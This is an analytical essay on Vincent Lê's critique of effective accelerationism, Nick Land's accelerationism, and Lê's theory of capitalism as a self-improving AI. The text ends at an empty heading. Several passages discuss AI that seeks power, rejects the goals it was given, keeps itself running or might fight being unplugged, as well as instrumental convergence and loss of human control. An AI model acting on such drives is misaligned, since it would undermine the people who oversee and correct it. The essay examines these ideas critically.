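# Vincent Lê's critique of effective accelerationism

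## Vincent Lê and the case for effective accelerationism

Vincent Lê is a philosopher in Melbourne who wrote *Unknown Lands: Decoding Nick Land's Accelerationist Philosophy*, a study of the British thinker whom commentators usually call the father of accelerationism. Accelerationists believe that modern capitalism and technology should speed up, or inevitably will, but they disagree about where that leads. Lê criticizes effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and holds that speeding up technological development, especially in AI, is the best way to solve human problems. According to Lê, e/acc has borrowed Land's picture of markets and technology as one self-reinforcing process, techno-capital, but dropped his view that this process ends in human extinction.

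Lê makes the charge most directly in *The no-human future*, an essay published in Aeon magazine in June 2026. Lê writes that two groups have made the word "accelerationism" familiar: white supremacists who hope terror will bring on a race war, and technologists who expect something close to paradise. Lê thinks both groups misunderstand accelerationism.

Lê's reading of Land, which underlies that verdict, is older than e/acc. He earned a PhD at Monash University, worked as a researcher at The Terraforming, a think tank at the Strelka Institute in Moscow, and has published papers on Land since about 2017. In *Land Down Under*, a profile for the Melbourne newsletter The Paris End, Cameron Hurst (2026) reports that Lê wrote the bulk of *Unknown Lands* in 2017 and 2018. Index Press, a small local publisher, published the book with a 2025 date, and about a hundred people came to the launch in March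 2026. Hurst describes the book as the first book-length appraisal of Land's ideas, and adds that Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist whom Lê quotes as a spokesman for e/acc, ordered a copy. Lê also co-edited a 2025 volume on Nietzsche and tragedy. He shares his essays and interviews in his Substack newsletter, *Architechtonics*, including a 2023 podcast conversation titled "Capitalism as Singularity".

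### Where e/acc came from

In May 2022 Guillaume Verdon, using the Twitter name Beff Jezos, posted "Introducing effective accelerationism". Verdon is a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum machine learning at Google and later founded Extropic, which designs computer hardware around thermodynamics. He founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) with someone known by the pseudonym Bayeslord. Nadia Asparouhova (2024), in *Tech Strikes Back*, traces the idea to late-night audio conversations on Twitter during the pandemic, in which engineers at large technology companies complained about timid employers and a public that had turned against their industry. Verdon later said he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has close ties to research on the dangers of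 AI.

### The argument from physics

Beff Jezos and Bayeslord (2022) set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that they posted on 10 July 2022. They begin with the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter with a steady supply of outside energy tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs and dissipates more of that energy. Behind the proposal lies a result in statistical physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards. In simple form:

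P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(Q / kT)

Here Q is the heat the process releases into its surroundings, T is their temperature and k is a physical constant. The ratio grows exponentially with the heat released, so the more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to be reversed. Jezos and Bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy still available to do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy that has spread out beyond use).

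For the two founders, life is matter that has become good at capturing energy, and it replicates because more copies burn more fuel. Evolution is therefore a special case of the physical principle. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since a creature that recognises patterns can find new resources within its own lifetime. People form "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete, and under capitalism resources flow to those that are useful to civilization as a whole. Capitalism is therefore itself a form of intelligence, an idea the founders credit to Land. They advise people to help the process along.

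Verdon gave a more everyday version in December 2023 on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that a person produces far more heat than a rock of similar mass because the person eats and uses electricity. He described life as a sort of fire that tends to grow.

Verdon concludes more than the physics supports. The Crooks theorem compares the probability of a process with that of its reversal. It does not rank whole futures against each other, because which future arrives also depends on where matter starts and which paths are open to it. Burning a forest releases heat faster than leaving it standing, but that alone does not determine whether the forest burns this summer or stands for another century. A tendency is also not in itself a reason to assist it. Jezos and Bayeslord speak of following the "will of the universe", and a reader replied beneath their post with a story about a doctor who declines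 to treat a woman's cancer on the ground that the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil.

Verdon's answer, which he gave to Fridman, is that the options are to grow or die, so anybody who values consciousness must want civilization to expand. But this is a claim about competition and survival, which the history of societies could support or undermine, and the argument no longer depends much on the theorem.

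### Markets and the machine that "works for us"

The case for markets starts from a theorem by Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, who showed that natural selection raises average fitness at a rate that depends on how much fitness varies. When each type grows at a constant rate, the average growth rate rises at a speed exactly equal to the variance. Suppose half of an economy's capital sits in firms growing at 2% a year and half in firms growing at 10%. The average is 6% and the variance is 0.04 squared, or 0.0016, so the average rises at first by about 0.16 percentage points a year as the faster firms come to hold more of the capital. If every firm grew at 6%, the average would stay at 6%. Jezos and Bayeslord therefore want to protect variety, and they oppose heavy regulation because it makes everybody do the same thing.

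They doubt that regulators could do better by choosing well. Officials work with crude models of a rule's effects, information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top damages everything below. They argue that total surveillance would not help either, because no model simple enough for a human to understand could track an economy.

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, reaches the same view through economics. Andreessen helped create the first widely used web browser and co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which published the manifesto in October 2023. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that knowledge of what people want and what things cost is scattered among buyers and sellers, so no central planner can collect it. Prices carry that knowledge, which is why Andreessen calls the market a "discovery machine". He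 argues that new technology raises productivity and lowers prices, leaving people with money to spend on the new things entrepreneurs find to sell them. He expects this spiral to continue forever because he thinks human wants are endless. As evidence, he lists old problems and the inventions that relieved them: the Green Revolution for starvation, vaccines for pandemics, and electric light for darkness.

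Andreessen writes the lines Lê quotes against e/acc in this setting: "The techno-capital machine works for us. All the machines work for us." The manifesto's best support for them is the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technologies create, while the rest goes to everyone else. This is a serious point in e/acc's favour, but it describes economies in which humans did the buying and most of the work, and owned everything. The dispute is about whether the same split would hold once AI does most of the work.

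Verdon offers a mechanism for the AI case. When Fridman raised AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans, Verdon replied that people already do the selecting, because companies keep running the models that customers find useful and drop the others, much as our ancestors turned wolves into dogs. The comparison is fair as long as the customers are people and can still tell which models serve them.

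Andreessen and the founders of e/acc want somewhat different futures, though. Andreessen writes that humans will always be the masters of technology, and he hopes there will be 50 billion people or more. Jezos and Bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They expect intelligence to move into non-biological bodies to reach the stars, and they compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. Lê's complaint that techno-capital is tamed for human use fits Andreessen much better than the 2022 notes.

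### Why e/acc rejects AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of the worry is about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in almost every field. People might be unable to correct such an AI if its goals differed from theirs.

Andreessen believes that AI could prevent many common kinds of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls this a form of murder. Verdon also counts the future people whom a larger civilization could support. This argument is hard to answer when a delay makes nobody safer, but it is incomplete as a case against caution in general. If AI has some chance of killing everybody, the lives lost to delay have to be weighed against the lives that delay might save, and the result depends on how large that chance is.

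Neither man accepts that the chance is worth estimating, but their reasons differ. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen calls the fear of a murderous AI a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He asks the people who warn of extinction what hypothesis they are testing and what would prove them wrong, and he likens their movement to an apocalypse cult.

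Verdon's objection is about forecasting. Fridman asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI kills all or most humans, and he declined to give one. He said that society is a chaotic system in which small uncertainties grow exponentially, and that evolution has left us prone to imagine frightening futures and neglect the rest. Anyone who could make such forecasts, he argued, would be rich from the stock market. This is a reasonable warning against false precision. Yet in the same conversation Verdon said that the laws of physics make a "better and grander" future statistically likely. That is also a long-run forecast, so his objection seems to apply to it too, and its soundness depends on the thermodynamic argument.

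Verdon does not share the view of AI as a toaster either. In July 2026, he said on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold that current models have little or no interest in their own survival, but that this might change, and threats to unplug them could then lead to conflict.

The objection about power is the most concrete of e/acc's reasons. Andreessen borrows a story that economists tell about US Prohibition. Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers, who sold it illegally, profited from the ban. He sees the same pattern in the banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, after which the banks that had been "too big to fail" grew larger. He expects AI regulation to shelter a cartel of big companies in the same way. Verdon told Fridman that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization of power". He argued that one can always demand another decimal place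 of safety, and with it more surveillance. He thinks one of the biggest existential risks is a world in which a few companies and a government hold all the capable AI.

This argument is about who should control AI, and it does not require predicting what a superintelligence would do. It has some support, since established companies have often shaped regulation to their own advantage. However, someone could accept all of it and still think the technology is dangerous.

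The founders also reject less than their slogans suggest. Asparouhova quotes Bayeslord insisting that e/acc has nothing against alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, which Bayeslord prefers to call "reliability engineering". The founders oppose letting fear determine the pace of development. Verdon expects the market to provide caution because, he argues, nobody will invest in things that hurt them. When Fridman objected that markets contain manipulation and bad information, Verdon answered that free speech would let people find out which technologies are good for them.

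### From memes to politics

In March 2023, Verdon and Andreessen took part in a Twitter Space, a live audio discussion, where Verdon described e/acc as a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity". The joking was deliberate. Verdon told Fridman that it is very hard to argue with a cartoon frog, and so the movement grew before serious people thought to oppose it. The technology site 404 Media noted that Andreessen had put "e/acc" in his Twitter name by that autumn. His manifesto listed Jezos, Bayeslord and Land among its "patron saints". Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, also adopted the label. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Verdon, after its reporters compared recordings of his voice.

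Lê writes that donations and memes from e/acc-aligned figures helped return Donald Trump to the presidency in 2024. Trump then announced Stargate, a project of OpenAI and its partners that aims to invest up to $500 billion in AI by 2029. It is hard to say how much of this e/acc brought about as a doctrine, because investors in AI had ordinary commercial reasons to want a friendly president. The alliance also quickly disappointed some observers. 404 Media headlined a later article *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. "Decel" is e/acc's word for someone who wants to slow technology down.

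Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted a 2023 conversation about it between Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, filed under "Perennial". Verdon has spent the year in debate, while calls to slow AI development have multiplied. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), which the firm posted in April, he argued with Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin favours a more careful acceleration that guards against concentrated power and loss of control.

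In the Manifold interview, Verdon said that people who dwell on AI catastrophe make it more likely. He called this "hyperstition", a term from Land's circle for fictions that make themselves real. He now thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power between one company or country and the rest, and he recommends open-source models as an imperfect remedy. He also said that nobody has the power to stop progress, which is hard to reconcile with his warnings about "killing AI in the womb". He thinks people can, however, avoid needless suffering along the way.

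Hsu also asked Verdon what he would say to someone who simply does not want the human "ape body" to lose its central place. Verdon said he understood the wish. In his view, people who stay biological and unchanged will "progressively become low fitness and die out". Others will alter their genes, perhaps with guidance from machines, or merge with machines, and some minds will have no tie to humans at all. He expects some to follow each of these paths, and said he was at peace with that.

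## Nick Land's philosophy as Lê reads it, and the charge that e/acc misreads it

Verdon's calm about unmodified humans dying out has a precedent in Nick Land, who told a 1994 conference that nothing human would make it out of the near future. Land reached this view through philosophy and drew little on the physics that Verdon relies on. Lê's Aeon essay reconstructs Land's reasoning.

### One motive behind two kinds of politics

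Land, born in Britain in 1962, wrote a doctorate on Martin Heidegger's reading of the poet Georg Trakl and then taught philosophy at the University of Warwick. In 1995 he and the philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (Ccru), a group of students, artists and theorists who mixed philosophy with computing, rave music and the occult. After years of heavy amphetamine use, Land had a breakdown and left academia in the late 1990s. He later worked in Shanghai as a journalist and travel-guide editor. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a New Yorker report reposted by Kritik Bakış, describes how his 2012 essay "The Dark Enlightenment" gave neo-reaction, an online movement that wants to replace democracy with states run like companies, a philosophical grounding.

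Land went from the revolutionary left to the far right. Lê argues that Land's critique of anthropomorphism explains both positions. Anthropomorphism here means the habit of treating reality as if it were centred on human beings and their values. Around 1988 Land thought a revolt against capitalism would break this habit, but by 1993 he thought capitalism would break it more thoroughly than any revolutionary could.

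*The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), which Land wrote between the two positions, is good evidence for this. Hurst quotes its "one simple criterion of taste in philosophy", which is to avoid "the vulgarity of anthropomorphism". Other readers see a break. Rios (2025), in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, notes that Land has distanced himself from the early texts as belonging to "another life", and finds that he predicts a different kind of future in the late writings than in the early ones. Lê could accept both points, since Land could have disowned his early style and politics and still be driven by the same dislike.

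Land's recent politics are harder to fit into this reading. Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* (2025), reports him saying that mass immigration alarms him "because I like liberalism". That sounds like attachment to a particular human culture. Lê attributes to Land the view that liberal and Protestant populations make modern capitalism easier, so he could answer that Land might value them only as a means. But if every human preference can count as serving the machine, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim that Land has a single motive.

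### What Land takes from Kant and Bataille

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that the mind arranges sensory input in space and time, and under concepts such as cause. People therefore know things only as they appear to the human mind, not as they are in themselves. Kant used this to explain synthetic a priori judgements, such as "every event has a cause", which tell us something about the world although we do not learn them from experience. He called finding the mind's limits "critique". Land keeps the idea that people mistake the structure of their own minds for the structure of reality, but turns it against Kant, for whom everything knowable already fits the human mind.

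Land's 1988 essay "Kant, Capital, and the Prohibition of Incest" gave the argument a political form. For Kant, the mind understands every object through categories it already has. Land argued that capital likewise deals with every other society through prices and property rights it has already fixed, so it can trade with people without learning anything from them. Lê recounts that Land compared this economy to apartheid because the West uses other peoples' labour while keeping them from wealth and power. Land's remedy at the time was revolution, including what he called "feminist violence". A revolt could serve as a critique of anthropomorphism because the "human" viewpoint it attacked belonged, in practice, to the European owner who had set the terms.

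Death matters more to Land than any revolt, however. On Lê's reading, Land concludes that reality cannot depend on our values, because they die with us. In an earlier paper on Land and the philosopher Ray Brassier, Lê calls death the "transcendental critique of anthropocentrism", using Kant's word for an inquiry into what makes experience possible. Brassier gives death the same role but ties it to the eventual end of the solar system, which politics cannot affect. The comparison is awkward for Land because, if the aim is to show that the universe does not revolve around us, the death of the sun shows it just as well without anyone speeding up capitalism.

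Land takes his account of energy from the French writer Georges Bataille, and Lyddon, in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, connects it with Land's interest in excess. Bataille argued that the sun gives out energy and gets nothing back. Living things receive more than they need to survive, and they use some of the surplus to grow. When they can grow no further, they have to waste the rest, which human societies do through luxury, sacrifice and war. Bataille therefore thought economists were wrong to start from scarcity and usefulness instead of surplus and waste.

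Verdon starts from almost the same premise about energy but infers that civilization ought to expand. Bataille and Land see nothing in the flow of energy that favours humans over any other means of using it up, and Land does not promise that this process will turn out well for people.

### Where Land leaves Deleuze and Guattari

Land's view of capitalism comes mainly from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They think capitalism "deterritorializes" people and goods, loosening them from fixed places and customs, as when a peasant tied to a village becomes a worker who can sell their labor to anyone. At the same time, it "reterritorializes" them, holding the loosened parts together with new fixed arrangements such as the nation state and the private family. In the passage that accelerationists cite most, Deleuze and Guattari ask whether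 a revolutionary should withdraw from the world market or go further in its direction, and suggest that the process has not gone far enough.

Deleuze and Guattari hoped that this would free human desire from social constraint, but by *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980) they had become more cautious about tearing everything down. Land keeps the idea of loosening and treats the new states and families as brakes that human societies put on capital. In Verso's *On Nick Land*, the theorist McKenzie Wark describes the result as Deleuze and Guattari "without vitalism", meaning without their confidence in life as a creative force.

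The difference is clearest in how each uses the phrase "body without organs". Deleuze and Guattari took it from the playwright Antonin Artaud and used it for a body whose parts no longer have fixed functions. For them, it was something people could experiment with in how they lived. As Lê reads him, Land expects the body without organs to take its final form as an artificial superintelligence that arrives with human extinction, according to a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026).

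Land describes a feedback loop in which firms invest their profits from commerce in technology, which makes commerce faster and more profitable. In his account, firms eventually invest in machines that think. In 1993 Land called capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that builds itself from the resources of its enemy, mankind. His 1994 talk "Meltdown" describes markets that "learn to manufacture intelligence" while political institutions try to gain control.

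This is also how capitalism takes over the work of critique. A philosopher can only argue that human thought is one limited kind among others, but a machine that outthinks everyone would demonstrate it. Hurst quotes Land comparing human brains to medieval villages, which were cramped places to do engineering.

The step from there to welcoming extinction is much weaker. People can learn that their minds are limited and go on living, as they did after learning that the earth goes round the sun. It also isn't obvious that a superintelligence would escape the limits Kant described. Any finite mind has to take in data and sort it in some way, so the machine would presumably know the world as it appears to a machine. Lê says that Land is committed to "an absolute – if inhuman – knowing of the real". A very large artificial mind might have inhuman knowledge, but Land needs a further argument to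 show that this knowledge would be absolute.

*The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment*, published in Compact, objects that Land's prophecy of extinction gives history a set goal, which then justifies everything that led up to it. If so, Land may fail his own test, because a history that builds towards the replacement of mankind is still about mankind.

### How a critic's word reached Silicon Valley

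Land did not call any of this accelerationism. The theorist Benjamin Noys coined the word as a criticism. The New Yorker report dates the coinage to 2008 and describes Land as its target. Lê instead cites Noys's book *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), where the word describes an offshoot of French theory whose aim was "to radicalise capitalism itself: the worse the better". Lyddon lists the works Noys treats as foundational: *Anti-Oedipus*, Jean-François Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* and Jean Baudrillard's *Symbolic Exchange and Death*. Lê notes that Noys does not name Land in the 2010 book but makes the connection explicit in *Malign Velocities* (2014).

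Leftists were the first to adopt the insult. From about 2008, a group of bloggers, including the former Ccru member Mark Fisher, accepted much of Land's description of capitalism and tried to use it for socialist ends. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams followed in 2013 with a manifesto calling for technology to outgrow capitalism and serve everybody. Noys, who by 2025 was calling accelerationism a corpse, recalls "a brief age of manifestos" and anti-manifestos in e-flux (2025).

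White supremacists had meanwhile given "accelerationism" another meaning. Mattie Colquhoun, a writer who blogs as Xenogothic, explains in *Nowhere Fast* (2023) that since the late 2010s far-right accelerationists have wanted to worsen social conflict. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 included a section on accelerationism in his manifesto. Australia's security agency raised the country's terrorism threat level in August 2024, and when an interviewer asked the agency's director-general what an accelerationist was, he described a neo-Nazi.

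Effective accelerationism came last. Its founders acknowledged a debt to Land, as did Andreessen, who counts him among his "patron saints". d'Ancona notes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that Land would firmly deny being an optimist.

### The charge, and how well it fits

Lê objects that both current movements keep the acceleration but restore a human goal. White supremacists take from Land the idea that pushing modern society to breaking point will bring radical change. But Lê writes that they "take a step backwards" by hoping to revive old human traditions, whereas Land expects a passage beyond humanity altogether. Effective accelerationists want abundance and cures for disease, and Andreessen calls the techno-capital machine "pro-human". Lê contrasts this with Land's philosophy, which began as an "ecstatic" embrace of extinction and in which the most that people can do for the future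 is get out of its way.

This account of Land's goal is right, and other readers had reached it before the Aeon essay. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) presents Land as the sharpest accelerationist thinker and as someone who embraces extinction, though the essay aims to find a moral outlook that preserves human agency. Matt Southey, who wrote a dissertation on Land, likewise says that e/acc differs from Land in wanting acceleration to benefit humans. Southey adds that Land is not worried because Land thinks greater intelligence brings higher values. Land thus expects much the same outcome as people who fear AI, but does not consider it a loss.

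Land's own remarks support Lê's reading, although the clearest of them do not mention e/acc. In San Francisco in early 2026, the musician Grimes asked him whether machines could be directed towards human ends or whether AI would eat the universe. He predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". A few months earlier, he had told Sobchak that "the acceleration isn't progress", and that optimism and pessimism are emotional categories that do not apply to it.

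Lê contrasts Land with white supremacists, writing that Land has no interest in preserving any human population, and nothing in Land's philosophy aims at an ethnostate. But Hurst finds Land's feed on X full of race-focused crime statistics and antisemitic theories. Although Land and the far right expect different long-term outcomes, they share more of their current politics than Lê's contrast suggests.

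### What a misreading would prove

The claim that e/acc misunderstands Land is much safer than the claim that it misunderstands accelerationism, because Land did not coin the word "accelerationism", and a movement can adopt a word without following its source. Lê himself told Land that he does not find the term especially useful for describing what capital does.

Some e/acc supporters openly depart from the older accelerationism, so it isn't clear that they are misreading it. In December 2023 the YouTuber Joe Scott traced the word's history in a video, and Garry Tan replied that the video was "disconnected from reality" because technological optimism is at the core of e/acc. Tan called himself a moderate Democrat and said the movement wanted as much human abundance as possible. He was distinguishing e/acc from the older doctrines, which is different from misreading them. The charge is stronger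 against Andreessen, who names Land as an inspiration and borrows his vocabulary while promising that the machine works for us. Acid Horizon's *Effective Accelerationism*, a December 2023 podcast episode with Colquhoun, already included the complaint that Andreessen misunderstands his manifesto's influences.

Whether e/acc misreads accelerationism depends heavily on which original version one has in mind. In Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Colquhoun, who still identifies as an accelerationist, dismisses e/acc as a rebranding of free-market optimism and finds it embarrassing that the movement has dropped the "revolutionary sentiment". Colquhoun's model is Fisher, who wanted to speed up only what capitalism starts and then has to obstruct, above all desires it cannot satisfy. If work on an open-source project left people wanting to work without bosses, for example, a Fisherian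 would encourage that wish but have no interest in raising a company's output. Land, by contrast, admired capitalism and thought desire was incompatible with communism.

Lê and Colquhoun therefore both accuse e/acc of losing something essential, which for Lê is the extinction of humanity and for Colquhoun is the revolt against capitalism. Colquhoun also says that the bloggers of 2008 found Land's analysis accurate but "fundamentally disagreed with his conclusions", and Lê faults e/acc for doing something very similar. If the left could accept Land's diagnosis and argue for a different outcome, so can Andreessen, and his argument should be judged by whether that outcome is plausible.

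Land does not insist on fidelity either. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê asked him whether Deleuze and Guattari had really been on capitalism's side. Land answered that he did not care what they wanted, and that they had "absolutely zero authority" for him. He then turned to communists who want to accelerate capitalism because they expect it to abolish human labour and give everybody free time. He said he has theoretical quibbles with them, but if they recommend acceleration, "then I'm your brother", whatever they think it will lead to.

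Land said this about communists, not e/acc, but the same reasoning would make Verdon and Andreessen his allies, since their expectations would matter to him much less than the data centres they help to build. He told his San Francisco audience that human desire is a vessel for ends outside our control. On that view, engineers who build AI to help humanity are serving those ends, and misunderstanding Land may even make them more useful.

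The charge counts against e/acc's truth only if Lê can also show that whatever makes techno-capital drive itself forward also makes it indifferent to people. Anyone who accepted the first claim would then have to accept the second. Land makes an argument of this kind in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). He writes that capital is nothing but the accelerating factor itself and that "runaway consumes its identity", in lines reproduced in Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch* (2019). Capital would then shed human benefit, like its other features, whenever that benefit slowed it down.

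This holds only as a definition. If "capital" means whatever accelerates, it is trivially true that capital drops anything that slows it down. Citing Land cannot show that the actual economy, with its customers, owners and courts, is capital in that sense, because that is an empirical question. Andreessen could reply that the economy accelerates because it serves people, who pay for what they like. Lê would then have to explain why their payments would stop mattering once machines can do the buying and the work.

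In the same 2017 text, Land compares the modern condition to a brake failure. He argues that deciding anything would now take too long, so events increasingly just happen. If he is right, acceleration doesn't need a movement to promote it, but if people can still direct events, e/acc has to defend the direction it recommends as well as the speed.

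## Lê's own account of capitalism, AI and AI safety

In the second part of his conversation with Land, Lê proposes a mechanism by which techno-capital would one day stop serving the people who pay for it. Much of the exchange is about economics because Lê is currently researching the Austrian School, the tradition of Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. Land agreed with most of Lê's theory but thought Lê stated it too confidently.

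### Means-ends reversal and competitive selection

Lê defines capitalism by two processes, the first of which he calls means-ends reversal. Competing producers can't afford to spend most of their profits on themselves, since a rival who bought better machines with the money would soon undersell them. They therefore put "the vast bulk" of their profits into the means of production, earn more, and invest that too. Each may have started out wanting a comfortable life, but improving production has become the goal of everybody in the market.

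The second process is competitive selection, which determines what counts as an improvement. Producers bet on different technologies, and lower costs, cheaper goods and higher profits in the market show which ones work better.

An invented example, which is not Lê's, shows how the two fit together. Two firms each start with capital of 100 and earn 10% a year. One reinvests 90% of its profit and the other 20%, so their capital grows by 9% and 2% a year. After 20 years they hold:

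100 × 1.09^20 ≈ 560

100 × 1.02^20 ≈ 149

The thriftier firm began with half of the combined capital and now has 79% of it. Neither firm has changed its habits, but selection alone has raised the share of their combined profit that they reinvest from 55% to about 75%.

The sums do not show that anyone is better off. Over the 20 years, the thrifty firm's owners take out about 51 to spend, and the other firm's owners about 194. The thrifty firm's yearly payout overtakes its rival's only in the 33rd year. A third firm that reinvested everything would outgrow both, reaching 673 after 20 years, but would never pay its owners anything. Customers might gain a great deal from any of these firms, as Andreessen would point out, but the growth figures would be the same whether the firms sold insulin or cigarettes. The example also assumes a 10% return, which depends on somebody continuing to buy.

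Actual companies are less single-minded than Lê's description suggests. Large listed firms commonly pay out much of their profit in dividends and share buybacks, though shareholders can reinvest the money elsewhere. Land complained in the same conversation that societies treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs and spend the eggs on other projects. Lê can accept this because he thinks the reversal is a matter of degree.

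### Why Lê thinks every agent does this

Lê extends his claim beyond firms, telling Land that capitalism, in his sense, is a "universal and necessary condition of possibility for any goal-directed intelligence". In this phrase, which uses Kant's vocabulary, he means that nobody could pursue a goal without doing some of what capitalism does. A hunter who stops to sharpen a spear would be doing it in a small way. Lê regards modern industrial capitalism, which he dates from roughly the 17th century, as the fullest form of something that was always possible.

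Lê first developed this account through the work of Friedrich Nietzsche. His doctoral thesis, *Artificial Will* (2024), criticizes two theories of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* shaped the field of AI safety, thinks people could program an AGI with practically any goal. Reza Negarestani thinks an AGI would have to choose and revise its goals in discussion with other reasoning beings. Lê objects that both theories treat intelligence as having no goals of its own.

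The thesis argues that an agent with any goal needs intelligence, creativity and resources to reach it, according to the chapter summary in *Dr Vincent Le*, a page from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Lê groups these under Nietzsche's word "power". He takes Nietzsche's doctrine of the will to power to mean that power is the basic goal, though people usually think of it as a means to other things. He finds the competitive half of his theory in Nietzsche's writings on Greek contests, experimental science and natural selection. The summary calls this a "creative reconstruction", so Lê is not claiming that Nietzsche had a theory of markets or machines.

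Mises makes the argument more systematic. In *Human Action* (1949), he tried to derive economics from the bare fact that people use means to reach ends and weigh what they gain against what they give up. On this view, all action involves profit and loss, even without money. Lê told Land that the book may be the greatest work of transcendental philosophy since Kant. But Mises also insisted that a market consists only of the conscious decisions of individuals. Lê rejects this and prefers Hayek's view of the market as a self-organising order. The disagreement matters because, if Mises is right, the market has no goal of its own that could replace people's ends.

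The nearest idea in AI safety is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with almost any goal will seek the same useful things. Bostrom (2012) defends it in *The Superintelligent Will*, alongside the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Lê (2024), in *Reason Strikes Back*, a course outline for the Melbourne School of Continental Philosophy, gives Bostrom's list of these things as self-preservation, "goal-content integrity" (keeping one's goals unchanged), better thinking, better technology and more resources. Lê told Land that Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro only come close to means-ends reversal, and that they leave out competition.

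Bostrom has a good reason to stop there, because something can be useful for every goal without being the goal itself. A person saving for a house needs money, and would need it for nearly any other plan, but can stop saving once the house is paid for. Goal-content integrity counts directly against the reversal. An AI that wanted to cure diseases would have reason to avoid becoming one that wanted only power, because it would then cure fewer diseases. When Lê names the basic drives, he usually lists intelligence, creativity and resources, and omits goal-content integrity.

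Lê makes the boldest form of the argument in Urbanomic's *Artificial Will*, a book chapter with the same title as the thesis. He argues that because every goal requires means, acquiring means is "the true transcendental end of intelligence". The premise supports only the weaker conclusion that every agent will seek some power, not that any agent will seek it without limit or for its own sake.

Lê is more careful in *Artificial Will* (Le, 2025), the abstract of a talk at Deakin University, which says that an AGI "might" reject the goals we give it and pursue power instead. Competition could lead to this. Suppose many AIs compete, and a few value resources for their own sake. Those few won't stop acquiring more when they have enough for some other purpose, so they may end up with most of the resources, much as the thrifty firm does.

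That is a better argument, but it depends on who chooses which AIs survive. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, argues that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AIs if far-sighted people select for traits such as docility. This supports Verdon's comparison with dog breeding. The paper also grants that AIs that reproduced and competed without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. Lê's case is therefore strongest as a warning about what happens when people lose control of selection, a narrower claim than one about every possible intelligence.

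### An AI older than computers

Lê thinks that people who wait for superintelligence are overlooking capitalism. In *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier course outline, Lê (2022) describes capitalism as "an already existing artificial superintelligence". He places the technological singularity, the point at which technology starts to improve itself beyond human control, among Dutch and English experiments in farming and industry between the 17th and 19th centuries. In *Capitalism as Singularity*, his note on the 2023 podcast interview with James Ellis, he repeats that the singularity has already happened. He described capitalism slightly more cautiously to Land, as an advanced AI and perhaps "a superintelligence in the making".

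Capitalism and AI are alike in their capacity for self-improvement. Researchers imagine an AI that redesigns itself and uses its new abilities to do so again, and industrial economies have long used machines to build better machines. But an economy has no single plan, and the people in it want incompatible things. A listener commenting on Lê's podcast note asked why he uses the word "intelligence" at all, since blind trial and error would produce the same results. Without the word, Lê would still have an important claim about how production improves, but he would find it harder to argue that the process has drives of its own.

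Chatbots play little part in this theory. One reader of Lê's newsletter objected that AI has so far been quite familiar, and that mathematics and physics limit what any mind could think. A reply, apparently from Lê, suggested thinking of AI "more in terms of markets or capitalism than in terms of LLMs" (large language models, the systems behind chatbots). On this view, a docile chatbot would not refute the theory, nor would an impressive one do much to confirm it.

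The 2022 course does use one computer system as a case study, the Go-playing programs of the AI company DeepMind, which beat the best human players with unexpected strategies. A 2017 version learned only by playing against itself, which makes it a good example of improvement through competition. However, it doesn't illustrate means-ends reversal well, because its goal was still to win at Go after it became superhuman.

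A journalist writes in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* that left-wing friends make the same comparison, calling capitalism "the real misaligned superintelligence", and adds that this is "not exactly reassuring". The friends seem to offer it as a reason to worry less about AI. On Lê's account, it should make them worry more, because building AGI would give more capable machines to a process that people already struggle to direct.

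### Politics as the friendly AI project

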